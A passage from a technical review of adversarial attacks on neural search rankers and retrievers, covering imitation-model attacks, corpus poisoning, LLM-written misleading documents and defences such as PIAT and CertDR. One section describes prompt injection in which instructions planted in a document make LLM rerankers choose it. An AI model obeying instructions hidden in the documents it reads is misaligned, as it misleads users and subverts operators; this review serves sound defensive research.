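| Random shifts, no synonym list and no checks with the target | 5.8% | 10.6% |

With the checks in place, random shifts do almost as well as the surrogate's gradients. The attacker can try up to 50 swaps on a web page, and the attack counts as a success if the page moves up even one place. If each swap had an independent 5% chance of helping, at least one of 50 swaps would help 92% of the time.

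The last two rows are better evidence of transfer. Without feedback, the surrogate's gradients raise 39.6% of the pages in the ranking, compared with 5.8% for random shifts. The gradient directions transfer to the target, but most of the headline rate comes from querying the target during the attack.

### PAT: imitation without feedback

In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) used the target model only to train the imitation model. Their attack, PAT, then generates a six-word phrase, called a trigger, and places it at the start of a passage. They attacked the rerankers BERT-Large and MiniLM. MiniLM is smaller and has a different design and pretraining.

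Their imitation model learns more from each list than PRADA's surrogate does. For each query, they took the target's top 25 passages and four others. Each pair of these 29 passages is a training example, in which the model learns to score the passage the target ranked higher above the other. This gives 406 examples per query and about 2.7 million in all. The imitation model was already trained to rank on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia.

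The finished imitation of MiniLM shared 77.0% of its top ten results with MiniLM, and the imitation of BERT-Large shared 71.3% with BERT-Large. Two models of the same design that differed only in their random starting point shared 75.3%, so the imitations were about as close to their targets as a retrained copy might be.

PAT builds the trigger one word at a time. It chooses among possible next words using the imitation model's relevance score, the fluency of the phrase, and how plausibly the phrase and the passage belong together. For a misspelt query about the eruptions of "pavolf", the trigger "is known as torvolf" moved a passage about the Seven Years' War from 998th place to 65th.

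The main test used the five lowest of about 1,000 passages for each of 100 queries:

| Trigger crafted on | Tested on | Average places gained | Reached the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of BERT-Large | The imitation itself | 472 | 22.0% |
| Imitation of BERT-Large | BERT-Large | 417 | 21.6% |
| Imitation of BERT-Large | MiniLM | 269 | 6.0% |
| Imitation of MiniLM | The imitation itself | 486 | 25.8% |
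| Imitation of MiniLM | MiniLM | 373 | 15.2% |
| Imitation of MiniLM | BERT-Large | 316 | 19.4% |

Attacks built on an imitation model keep 77% to 88% of their average gain against the reranker it imitates, and 57% to 65% against the other reranker. Imitating the target itself, rather than the other reranker, more than doubles the share of passages that reach the top 100 for MiniLM, but makes little difference for BERT-Large. The two targets are not very different, since both were trained on MS MARCO.

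Liu, Kang and colleagues also crafted triggers on a reranker that was trained on MS MARCO's labels and did not imitate either target. Only 2.4% of passages with these triggers (about 12) reached MiniLM's top 50, compared with 3.8% (about 19) for triggers from the imitation of BERT-Large and 10.2% (about 51) for triggers from the imitation of MiniLM. This is good evidence that imitation helps PAT, although the counts are small.

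The paper's introduction gives higher figures, with triggers raising nearly 98% of the passages and putting nearly 40% into the top 100. These figures match the results for a version with no fluency or coherence requirements. Pasting in the query put about 90% of the passages into the top 100.

The success rate is also easy to inflate here, because a passage near the bottom of a list has little room to fall. An older attack, transferred to MiniLM from a BERT model that had not been trained to imitate MiniLM, raised 76.0% of the passages, but the average gain was only 40 places and no passage reached the top 100.

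### Topics, whole sentences and mixed edits

A seller would prefer one edit that works for many searches. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, called the task of finding such an edit TARA. They formed 200 groups of 20 related queries, such as searches for all-inclusive resorts, and chose documents with an average rank of 95 to 100 out of 100.

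Their attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries edits and learns from a numerical reward, here supplied by the surrogate. The program is penalised unless the edited document outscores a slightly higher-ranked one for every query in the group. A five-word trigger raised 48.6% of the documents for all 20 queries, compared with 27.5% for PAT. The average gain was 36.7 places, and 6.5% of the documents reached the top ten. Replacing 50 words with synonyms was less effective, raising 40.1% for all queries and moving 1.5% into the top ten.

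Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on a target that changes over time. When its operators retrained it to treat documents that rose suspiciously fast as irrelevant, the trigger's success rate across all 20 queries fell to 19.8%, even though the attacker kept updating the surrogate.

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, used the surrogate only to score relevance, and generated the added text with BART, a language model that fills gaps in text. Their attack, IDEM, gives BART the query, the words "It is known that", a blank and the document. BART writes up to 500 sentences of at most 12 words to fill the blank. The attacker then tries each sentence at every position in the document and picks the sentence and position with the best mix of coherence and relevance.

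IDEM produces much more natural text than swapping words, as PRADA does. One of PRADA's edits resulted in the claim that eye contact with a baby "can help you bondage". In tests on documents originally ranked 51st to 100th, IDEM left average perplexity almost unchanged, at 36.4 compared with 37.3 for the originals, while PRADA raised it to 94.4.

*Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) presents RL-MARA, an attack that combines edits to words, phrases and sentences. One learned component identifies the vulnerable places in a document and chooses the kind of edit for each. Existing methods, including PRADA's and PAT's, generate the edits. A second component then decides which edits to apply and in what order, within a total limit of 25 words. The reward combines the surrogate's relevance score with ChatGPT's rating of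 how natural the text is.

They compared the attacks on the same documents with the same 25-word budget. The table shows results for documents that started at the bottom of a list of 100. RankLLM is a reranker that learned from ChatGPT's rankings.

| Attack | BERT: rose | BERT: top ten | RankLLM: rose | RankLLM: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting query terms | 89.5% | 23.6% | 89.8% | 19.7% |
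| PRADA | 78.9% | 9.6% | 68.9% | 6.7% |
| PAT | 82.3% | 18.3% | 75.6% | 14.9% |
| IDEM | 90.2% | 25.8% | 84.8% | 21.8% |
| RL-MARA | 98.9% | 36.9% | 95.6% | 34.3% |

Mixing different kinds of edits seems to matter for RL-MARA. When it could use only one kind in each document, the share of documents in BERT's top ten fell from 36.9% to 23.9%. The attack also works on a third reranker, but Liu, de Rijke and colleagues trained a separate surrogate for each target. The results therefore show that the method can be repeated on different rankers, but not that one edited document would work against all of them.

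### How closely the surrogate has to match

The TARA and RL-MARA papers both argue that their surrogates resemble the targets closely enough for attacks to transfer. They measure the resemblance by comparing the models' mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10). A query scores 1 if the first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, or 0 if none is in the top ten. MRR@10 is the average of these scores over all queries. In the TARA study, the surrogate scored 35.40 and the target 38.61, on a scale of 0 to 100.

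Two models can get similar scores and still rank results differently. If each puts the relevant result first for half the queries and misses it for the rest, both score 50, even if they succeed on opposite halves. Overlap between their ranked lists, which the PAT study measured, is better evidence that they rank alike.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also found that the black-box attack did almost as well as a white-box one. The black-box attack raised 48.6% of the documents for every query, with an average gain of 36.7 places, compared with 49.8% and 37.2 places for the white-box attack. But the white-box test used the surrogate as the target, so the two results are for different models. If the real target was easier to fool than the surrogate, much of the attack's effect could have been lost in transfer without lowering the success rate. The same caution applies to the shares calculated above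 for PAT. A better test would attack the real target using its own gradients and compare the result with that of the transferred attack.

In the RL-MARA study, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues tried a surrogate trained on queries from Natural Questions instead of MS MARCO. The 25.7% decrease they report is in the surrogate's own MRR@10, which fell from 37.86 to about 28, and not in attack success. They describe the attack as weaker but still effective. It is unclear whether the attacker had the target model rank results for the Natural Questions queries. If so, the surrogate would still be an imitation of the target.

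In the most informative test, Chen and colleagues attacked MiniLM with three surrogates. The first was trained on MiniLM's rankings for 6,837 queries, the second on its rankings for 200, and the third on Natural Questions, with no access to MiniLM. The table shows how many documents ranked between 51st and 100th moved into the top ten. Brittle-BERT is an earlier attack that uses HotFlip to add a string of words without regard for readability.

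| | Surrogate from 6,837 queries | Surrogate from 200 queries | No access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the target's top ten | 73.1% | 41.0% | 27.3% |
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| PAT | 30.6% | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3% | 33.2% | 43.4% |
| IDEM | 87.4% | 74.8% | 65.3% |

PAT loses nine-tenths of its effect without imitation, which agrees with the test in the PAT paper. Brittle-BERT keeps about half of its effect and IDEM three-quarters. PRADA rarely gets a document into the top ten with any surrogate. The share of documents it raises at all hardly depends on the surrogate (77.9%, 69.6% and 71.5%), as one would expect if most of its success comes from checking each swap with the target.

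Brittle-BERT did better with the surrogate that had never seen the target's output than with the one trained on 200 queries, even though the second agreed more with the target's top ten. The amount of training may explain this, since the first surrogate had 3.7 million examples from Natural Questions and the second had about 81,000. An attacker who can send only a few queries may therefore do better with a well-trained independent ranker than with a poor imitation.

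The independent surrogate falls further behind the best imitation when the documents start much lower in the ranking, as the formula based on gradient alignment would suggest. For the five lowest of about 1,000 documents, Brittle-BERT moved 17.7% into the top ten with the independent surrogate and 61.5% with the best imitation. IDEM moved 29.1% and 54.3%, respectively, and PAT moved none.

IDEM depends less on the surrogate because BART writes sentences that are relevant to the query whichever ranker scores them. For the query "what age can you wear baby on back in a carrier?", for example, it wrote "You can and should be wearing baby on back in a carrier." This is close to pasting the query into the document, which put 86.9% of the documents in the top ten without a surrogate. Shereen and colleagues found something similar with page images, where readable text written by Gemini worked on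 several retrievers and optimised pixels transferred to none.

### Planting passages for dense retrievers

All five attacks, from PRADA to RL-MARA, target rerankers, so they work only if the first-stage retriever also returns the edited document. Other researchers have attacked that stage through corpus poisoning, in which the attacker adds to the collection a few passages that a dense retriever will return for many queries.

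*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, a later replication, sets out the usual scoring rule. The retriever embeds the query as E(q) and the passage as E(p), and scores the pair by the product E(q) · E(p). An attacker with a set of training queries can look for a passage a with the highest average score:

average of E(q) · E(a) = (average of E(q)) · E(a)

The attacker therefore needs only the average query vector and can use HotFlip to change the passage one word at a time until its embedding points strongly in that direction.

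Zhou and colleagues' image attacks faced rankers that compare embeddings by distance, where one candidate can't be very close to two queries that are far apart. Dot products remove this obstacle if the embeddings can have any length, because the score then has no upper limit. For example, suppose two queries are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their correct answers are at (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). Each answer scores 1.5 for its own query, but a planted passage at (2, 2) scores 2 for both and comes first each time. Scaling all embeddings to length one would prevent this particular attack, though a passage could still score well for a group of similar queries.

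In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that supervised retrievers, which learn from labelled pairs of queries and passages, were harder to attack than other retrievers. Even so, the attack succeeded against them more than 50% of the time with up to 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection. The passages also worked on new queries and in unrelated collections, such as financial documents and online forums. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) introduced a better way to choose the words in such passages. Its success rates on ANCE, one of the supervised retrievers, were 15.24% and 17.44% higher than HotFlip's on two collections, and its passages also worked on new queries and subjects.

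These tests use new queries and collections, but the attacker still has the retriever's weights, so they don't show whether a second model shares the weakness. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) tested this and found that HotFlip passages transferred poorly to other retrievers. By contrast, *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes its attack as transferable. The attack trains a model to write a document whose embedding stays close to that of a genuine document while its words differ as much as possible. The documents are still nonsensical, but language models assign them higher probability than the output of earlier attacks.

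The PAT study offers a possible reason for the difference. It tested three versions of an older attack on BERT-Large and MiniLM, all crafted on a BERT reranker that had not been trained to imitate either model. The version that ignored readability kept 18% of its average gain on BERT-Large and 6% on MiniLM, while the version designed to produce natural text kept 49% and 25%. Nonsensical-looking strings may rely more on one model's peculiarities, whereas natural text has to use words that many models associate with the query. This evidence comes from rerankers, so it is only suggestive for retrievers. Readability also seems to matter less when the surrogate is a good copy of the target, because PAT's unconstrained triggers kept 97% of their average gain when transferred from the imitation of BERT-Large to BERT-Large itself.

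Most of the reported success of attacks that optimise individual words against rerankers comes from contact with the target, either by imitating it or by querying it during the attack. Brittle-BERT's 43.4% is the best evidence here of transfer to a reranker that the attacker has never queried, and even its strings often include words related to the query, such as "wear" for the question about baby carriers. IDEM's 65.3% is higher, but it comes from readable sentences about the query, so it is stronger evidence that rankers all tend to score such text highly than that they share a hidden flaw.

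## 2024 to 2026: generated documents that rise on many rankers at once

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used large language models to write the promotional text. The text reads naturally, and the attacker needs no gradients and sometimes no surrogate to produce it. The resulting documents often rise on several rankers at once but, as with IDEM's sentences, this may not mean that the rankers share a hidden weakness.

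### Query terms in irrelevant text

The simplest version of this attack doesn't need a language model. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted a search query into an unrelated passage. They tested this on five embedding models, which searched the whole MS MARCO collection, and four rerankers, which ordered the top 100 results of a word-matching search. The attacker knew the query but nothing about the ranker.

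With three copies of the query at the start, a passage on another subject reached the top five 34% to 47% of the time on the embedding models and 43% to 61% on the rerankers. Replacing the passage with random words raised the rate on eight of the nine models, to as much as 75%. Tamber and Lin suggest this is because random words have no coherent subject to compete with the query. No person would prefer random words to a real paragraph, so these rankers share a flaw that an attacker can exploit without optimisation.

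Language models that grade relevance don't share the rankers' weakness to inserted queries. GPT-4o gave a perfect score to at most 0.2% of the passages with an inserted query. It did much worse when Tamber and Lin put a random sentence into a passage that answered the query. It gave 31% to 53% of these passages a perfect score, depending on where the sentence was. With the sentence at the end, such passages reached the top five 54% to 84% of the time on the embedding models and 88% to 97% of the time on the rerankers.

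It is debatable whether this second result is a ranking error, since the passage still answers the query. The attacker benefits because readers also see the added sentence, which could be an advertisement or a false claim.

For most of these tests, Tamber and Lin altered each ranker's own top result, which an attacker might not know. They also had GPT-4o write relevant passages of about 100 words, without access to any of the nine rankers, and added a random sentence at the start of each. These passages ranked first 15% to 39% of the time on the embedding models and 25% to 54% on the rerankers, compared with at most 10% for the altered top results. Part of the gap may arise because an altered top result has to outrank its own original, which stays in the collection.

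### Documents written from examples

An attacker can also have a language model write the entire document. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) does this with few-shot adversarial prompting (FSAP). The prompt gives GPT-4o up to three documents containing false health claims, along with the queries they match, and asks for a new document for a target query. In one version the examples concern the target query, and in the other they concern unrelated queries. GPT-4o receives no feedback from a ranker.

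The experiments used two test collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations. The 2020 collection covers treatments for COVID-19, and the 2021 collection covers treatments for other conditions. Human assessors had labelled documents as helpful or harmful, and 49 topics had both kinds. For each topic, the generated document competed with up to ten helpful and ten harmful documents. The main measure is the share of helpful documents that the generated document outranks.

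The targets were two rerankers, MonoBERT and MonoT5, and two embedding models from OpenAI. Documents generated with examples from unrelated queries outranked about 90% of the helpful documents on average, with a high of 97.2% on MonoT5. Documents made by reversing the facts in a helpful document outranked 59% to 72%. Rewritten or paraphrased harmful documents often outranked below 50%, and in many cases did worse than the originals.

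The examples contributed little to these ranks. A baseline that gave GPT-4o only the query, its description and the desired false position did about as well, with a best score of 99.2%. The examples mainly made the documents harder to detect. When GPT-4o was the detector, 82.9% of the FSAP documents on COVID-19 passed, compared with less than half of the baseline's. For the 2021 topics, 94.3% of the FSAP documents and 83.4% of the baseline's passed. GPT-4o also wrote the documents, so another detector might give different results.

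The false claims don't seem to be necessary for a high rank either. Only 31.1% of the COVID-19 documents written by a smaller DeepSeek model took the intended false position, but the documents still outranked about 95% or more of the helpful ones. The low share of false claims also helps explain why 97.9% of the documents passed the detector, since a document without a false claim contains little to detect.

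Bigdeli and colleagues don't report a natural control, in which the same model writes truthful documents for the same queries. If those documents rose just as far, the experiment would show that rankers favour text written for the query over news articles and web pages written for other purposes. That preference would still help people who spread misinformation, but it would not be a weakness specific to misinformation.

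### Training a model to write promotional sentences

CRAFT, the attack that Bigdeli and colleagues present in *Led to Mislead*, does use feedback from a ranker. Its training has three stages:

1. A language model reads the query, the document to be promoted and the top five results, then writes candidate sentences. These can't contain the query or answer it directly, but must include at least five related terms. A program inserts each sentence at several positions and checks the document's new rank on the reranker MiniLM. The model then improves on its best sentences, for up to five rounds.
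2. A second language model learns to imitate the most successful sentences.
3. The second model writes several sentences for each document. Training compares the best one that reached the top ten, s⁺, with the best one that did not, s⁻.

The loss in the third stage is

L = −log σ(β [log π(s⁺) − log π(s⁻)])

where π(s) is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the successful sentence becomes more likely relative to the unsuccessful one. This stage raised the share of documents that moved from ranks 51–100 into MiniLM's top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%.

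To produce the final documents, the paper's method tries each sentence at each position, checks the result with the ranker and keeps the best version, although the paper states that the trained model needs no further access to the target. The MiniLM attack therefore used feedback from the ranker, as PRADA does, so the results on other rankers are better evidence of transfer.

The table shows how many documents from MiniLM's ranks 51–100 each attack moved into the top ten for MS MARCO queries. ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa are rerankers similar to MiniLM, Qwen3-Embedding is an embedding model, and RankZephyr is a large language model that orders lists of documents. EMPRA moves a sentence's embedding towards the query and turns the result into text. AttChain has a language model rewrite the document step by step, with feedback from the ranker.

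| Attack | MiniLM | ELECTRA | DistilRoBERTa | Qwen3-Embedding | RankZephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle-BERT | 12.9% | 18.1% | 16.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| IDEM | 32.1% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| AttChain | 34.5% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 23.2% | 15.9% |
| EMPRA | 43.5% | 42.9% | 37.1% | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| CRAFT | 44.5% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 27.6% | 19.0% |

CRAFT keeps almost all of its success on ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa, but both were trained on MS MARCO, as MiniLM was. It keeps only 62% and 43% on the two less similar rankers. Documents from the bottom of a list of 1,000 are harder to promote. CRAFT moved 22.2% of them into MiniLM's top ten, but only 4.6% into Qwen3-Embedding's and 5.6% into RankZephyr's.

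Brittle-BERT's unreadable strings keep only 5% of their success on RankZephyr, while the four attacks that add readable text keep 30% to 46%. This fits the idea that readable text contains something that makes very different rankers rank a document higher. But a large language model may also rank documents lower when they contain nonsense.

Bigdeli and colleagues had a language model label 200 of CRAFT's failed attacks. For documents that started at the bottom of the list, it attributed 67 of 100 failures to the new sentence drifting away from the query's subject. For those that started between 51st and 100th, the most common problem, in 40 of 100 failures, was that the sentence repeated what the document already said. These results also suggest that a sentence works mainly when it adds relevant content, although the labels are only a model's guesses about why each attack failed.

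The altered documents are hard to tell from ordinary ones by style. Their average perplexity was 42.5, compared with 45.1 for the originals and 135.3 for those altered by Brittle-BERT. A spam filter based on word use flagged them about as often as the originals. Neither test used a detector trained on CRAFT's output, so a defender who collected examples and trained one might do better.

Bigdeli and colleagues tested transfer only for the fully trained model. Without the same test after the second stage, we can't tell whether the third stage taught the model to write more relevant sentences or to exploit MiniLM's peculiarities.

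### Giving orders to a reranker

A reranker built on a large language model often reads several documents in one prompt and decides which is most relevant. Because such models follow instructions, they may obey one that an attacker has put in a document. This attack is called prompt injection, and it can use the same text in every document and against every ranker.

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends an earlier study of two fixed instructions. The first tells the model to choose the document that contains it, and the second redefines what counts as relevant. In the first test, the model chose among four documents, and the attack succeeded if it switched to the one with the instruction. In the second test, the model reordered the top 100 search results, and every irrelevant document contained the instruction.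 The table shows results for the first instruction, placed at the end of the document.

| Reranker | Switched to the attacker's document | nDCG, no attack | nDCG, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94.9% | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 6.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The nDCG test is a worst case because a real attacker would control only a few of the irrelevant documents. But the first test shows that one fixed text can work on models from four developers without tuning.

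Flan-T5 resists the attack even though it ranks documents almost as well as the much larger models. Yin and colleagues attribute this resistance to its architecture, in which a separate encoder reads the whole input before the model generates any output. Flan-T5 was also trained differently from the other models, so the comparison doesn't show that the architecture is the cause.

Larger models were generally more susceptible to these attacks, although not consistently. The attacks probably transfer because developers train most of these models to follow instructions, and the models don't reliably distinguish the operator's instructions from text in a document. Many rankers share this weakness, but it has little to do with how they judge relevance.

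### Optimised product descriptions

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, used gradients again but also required the text to be readable. Their method, RAF, adds up to 30 tokens to a product description, one at a time. For each position, gradients from Llama-3.1-8B narrow the vocabulary to 512 candidates. RAF then tests each candidate's effect on two losses, one for placing the product first and one for readability. It gives readability more weight where the model is confident about the next token.

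They shuffled the products before each trial, and calculated that a product would have an average rank of 5.5 without an attack. Earlier tests of an attack from 2024 had always put the target product last in the input. With shuffled lists, the target product's average rank under that attack was between 5.6 and 6.9 for every model and product type, no better than without an attack.

RAF did better. For cameras, text optimised on Llama-3.1-8B reached an average rank of 3.4 on that model and between 3.3 and 3.9 on three other open models of similar size. On GPT-5.1, the average was 5.76, slightly worse than the 5.5 that Xing and colleagues expect without an attack, though they describe the result as partial effectiveness. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, is the newest ranker in any of these controlled tests, so the tests don't show how the models of late 2026 would respond.

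A control experiment on Llama-3.1-8B shows that fluency alone is not enough. Text optimised only for readability gave an average rank of 5.81 across all product types, compared with 3.69 when the program also optimised for rank. The rank-optimised text was often ordinary sales language. It used nearly identical phrases about materials and ease of use for different products, and it credited one book with a literary prize. Such claims might also persuade a shopper, which could explain why they worked on other models.

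### AI search products

Products such as ChatGPT and Perplexity search for pages and write an answer from them, so a document's rank is only one influence on what the user sees. Most evidence about manipulating these products comes from press reports of very different kinds of tests.

Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. The programme's guest, Xiyang Hu, co-authored the RAF study and *Someone Hid It!*, which the programme links to. That paper is about attacks on retrievers, so it doesn't explain the deodorant case. One success is also little evidence of how often such attempts fail.

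*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but most of the researchers' other topics did not have the same success. An invented concept has no genuine pages to compete with, so the planted pages only had to be found. The result shows that false information can spread to several products quickly, but it is weak evidence that a planted page can outrank established ones.

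The company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Podqi did not alter any pages or compare different versions of them, so we don't know whether the shops' wording affected the chatbots' recommendations.

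### Fragile features or a shared idea of relevance?

The words of a query are a non-robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. They are useful because relevant documents tend to contain them, but an attacker can add them to any document. In this broad sense, keyword-rich text and an altered photograph exploit the same kind of weakness. People can see the words and guess that adding them will help, but an attacker needs gradients or many queries to the model to find the right pixel changes.

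A generated document might rise on many rankers for at least three reasons. It might really be more relevant, it might contain obvious signs of relevance that rankers overvalue, or its exact wording might trigger fragile features that the rankers share. Tamber and Lin's random words are a clear case of the second. The results for FSAP, CRAFT and RAF could involve any combination of the three.

An experiment could separate them by adding four different sentences to the same documents, all of the same length and with the same query terms:

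- a sentence optimised against one ranker
- an ordinary sentence about the query, written by the same language model without feedback from any ranker
- a paraphrase of the optimised sentence
- the words of the optimised sentence in random order

The researchers would then test all four versions on rankers with different designs and training data, none of which had been used for feedback. People would also judge each version's relevance without knowing how it was made.

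If the rankers have learned similar criteria for relevance, the ordinary sentence and the paraphrase should raise a document's rank about as much as the optimised sentence does. The human judgements would show whether those criteria are sound. If the rankers instead rely on the same fragile features, the optimised sentence should raise the rank clearly more than the other versions, even though people should see no difference between it and its paraphrase. The scrambled version would show how much of the effect comes from the words regardless of their order.

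Suppose the optimised sentence raises a document by 40 places on a new ranker, while the ordinary sentence and the paraphrase each raise it by 30. Only the extra 10 places would depend on the exact wording and so resemble the transfer of an altered image. The ordinary sentence serves as a control, as random noise does in image experiments.

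## 2022 to 2026: adversarial training and certified defences for text rankers

Words can't change by tiny amounts, so researchers have had to adapt Mądry and colleagues' method to text rankers, which they have done in two ways. Others have tried to prove that a ranker resists altered words, or to filter out altered documents before ranking. Most of these defences protect mainly against the kind of attack they were designed for. Several of the training methods leave ordinary search results as good as before, or slightly better, which rarely happened with image rankers.

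### Perturbing vectors or editing documents

One approach is to perturb the vectors that a ranker assigns to words or parts of words. If e stands for the vectors of a query and its documents, training minimises

L(θ, e) + max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, e + δ)

The first term is the ordinary loss, and PGD approximates the second, as it does for pixels. Training this way is fast, especially with a single PGD step. But e + δ usually matches no actual text, and a real word swap probably changes the vector by much more than ε, so the ranker trains mostly on changes that nobody can make to real text.

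The other approach is to attack real documents and train on the edited versions. These resemble what an attacker would submit, but searching for good edits takes much longer than a gradient step. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) left adversarial training out of its comparison because searching at every training step would have been too slow. Training on one kind of edit may also give little protection against another.

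### Training a ranker to keep its order

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, trained on edited documents. Their method, PIAT, starts from a distinction between two kinds of error. A ranker can put a document in the wrong place without any attack, or it can rank the document correctly but let an attacker move it. PIAT has a separate loss for each:

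L = λ L_nat + (1 − λ) L_adv

L_nat is an ordinary ranking loss on labelled documents. L_adv compares the ranker's order for a list before an attack with its scores afterwards. It needs no labels, because the target is the ranker's own original order. In one of three versions, called ListMLE, it is

L_adv = −Σ over positions j of log [ exp(s_j) / Σ over k ≥ j of exp(s_k) ]

where s_j is the score, after the attack, of the document that was in position j before it. Suppose two documents score 2 and 1. The loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.31. If synonyms raise the second document's score to 2.5, it overtakes the first, and the loss rises to about 0.97.

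For each of 100,000 training queries, Liu and colleagues used PRADA's synonym attack to change up to 20 words in each of ten documents. They then tested the rankers on 1,000 other queries, with nine altered passages in each list of 100. The table shows their results for a BERT reranker, with MRR@10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | MRR@10, no attack | MRR@10, attack | Altered passages that rose |
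|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.3 | 32.3 | 92.1% |
| With random synonyms | 37.1 | 33.2 | 63.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | 37.4 | 34.5 | 55.1% |
| PIAT (ListMLE) | 39.1 | 37.1 | 38.3% |

Plain adversarial training, which adds the altered documents to the training data and keeps the usual loss, lowers MRR@10 by about one point. PIAT raises it by almost one point and is also more robust. The balance between ranking quality and robustness depends on λ, which was 0.5 here. A much larger λ reduced robustness considerably and improved ranking quality only a little, while a much smaller λ reduced quality and improved robustness only a little.

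Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the information that PIAT extracts from unlabelled documents. This is plausible, but none of the methods they compare combines PIAT's loss with randomly chosen synonyms, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from attacking the documents and how much from the extra loss.

PIAT was trained and tested only on synonym swaps, a limitation its paper acknowledges. The results don't show whether it would resist a trigger like PAT's or an inserted sentence like IDEM's.

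In the paper's small transfer test, passages altered to fool BERT rose in rank 56.4% of the time on BM25, a word-matching formula with no neural network. Without a figure for random synonyms on BM25, it is hard to say how much of this is transfer.

### A guarantee against synonyms

An attacker may find edits that adversarial training did not cover, so Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on PRADA, looked for a certified defence. They call a ranked list certified top-K robust if no allowed set of synonym swaps can move any document from below position K into the top K.

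Their method, CertDR, resembles RetrievalGuard's averaging over noisy images. It makes many copies of a document, replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from a set of similar words, and averages the copies' relevance scores, which run from 0 to 1. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the two words' sets largely overlap, so the random copies remain much the same. The average score can rise by at most

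o = 1 − (product of the overlaps for the swapped words)

where each overlap is the smallest share of a word's set that it has in common with the set of any of its synonyms. CertDR certifies the list if the document in position K leads the next one by more than the largest o among the documents below it.

Suppose every overlap is 90%, and the documents in 10th and 11th place score 0.80 and 0.55. Two swaps can raise a score by at most 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is less than the 0.25 lead, so no document can enter the top ten. Three swaps could raise it by 0.27, so the guarantee fails. Wu and colleagues allowed the attacker to swap every word, so a list needs a large lead or very similar word sets for the guarantee to hold.

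With BERT as the ranker, CertDR certified the top result for only 15.5% of 200 queries on web pages and 14.0% on short passages. It certified the top ten for 3.0% on web pages and 9.5% on short passages.

The averaging also lowered the ranker's MRR@10 on web pages from 44.3 to 36.4, even after training on randomly altered text. Without that training, the score fell to 22.6.

Wu and colleagues also attacked the defended ranker with PRADA. On web pages, 40.0% of the altered documents rose in the ranking, compared with 96.7% for the undefended ranker and 57.0% for one trained on random synonyms. But the 40.0% covers only queries with a certified list, while the other two figures cover all queries. Only six of the 200 web-page queries (3.0%) had a certified top ten. Documents can still rise in a certified list, because the certificate only guarantees that documents outside the top ten stay out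 of it.

The proof also holds only if the defender knows which synonyms the attacker may use. It does not cover an inserted sentence or a word from outside the synonym table.

### Hiding words at random

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs no synonym table because it masks words instead of replacing them. It makes many copies of a document, masks a random share of the words in each, and averages the scores. If an attacker has altered only a few words, many copies will have all of those words masked. BERT learns to predict masked words during pretraining, so it handles gaps well, and further training on masked documents prepares it to rank them.

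Suppose a document has T words, of which k stay visible, and an attacker alters R of them. The chance that at least one altered word is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b words from a. For a 58-word passage with three altered words, this chance is about 98% if 41 words stay visible (30% masking), but only 28% if six do (90% masking).

The paper reports a guarantee based on this quantity, but the proof contains an error. The guarantee is that the attack can raise the average score by at most α · β · Δ, where α = 1/C(T, k) is the probability of any one choice of visible words and β is an average score between 0 and 1. The probability Δ already includes α, so the formula counts α twice.

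A two-word text shows the problem. One word is visible at a time, and the attacker changes one word. If the original text always scores 0 and the new word scores 1 whenever it is visible, the average rises by 1/2, but the formula's upper bound on the rise is 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4.

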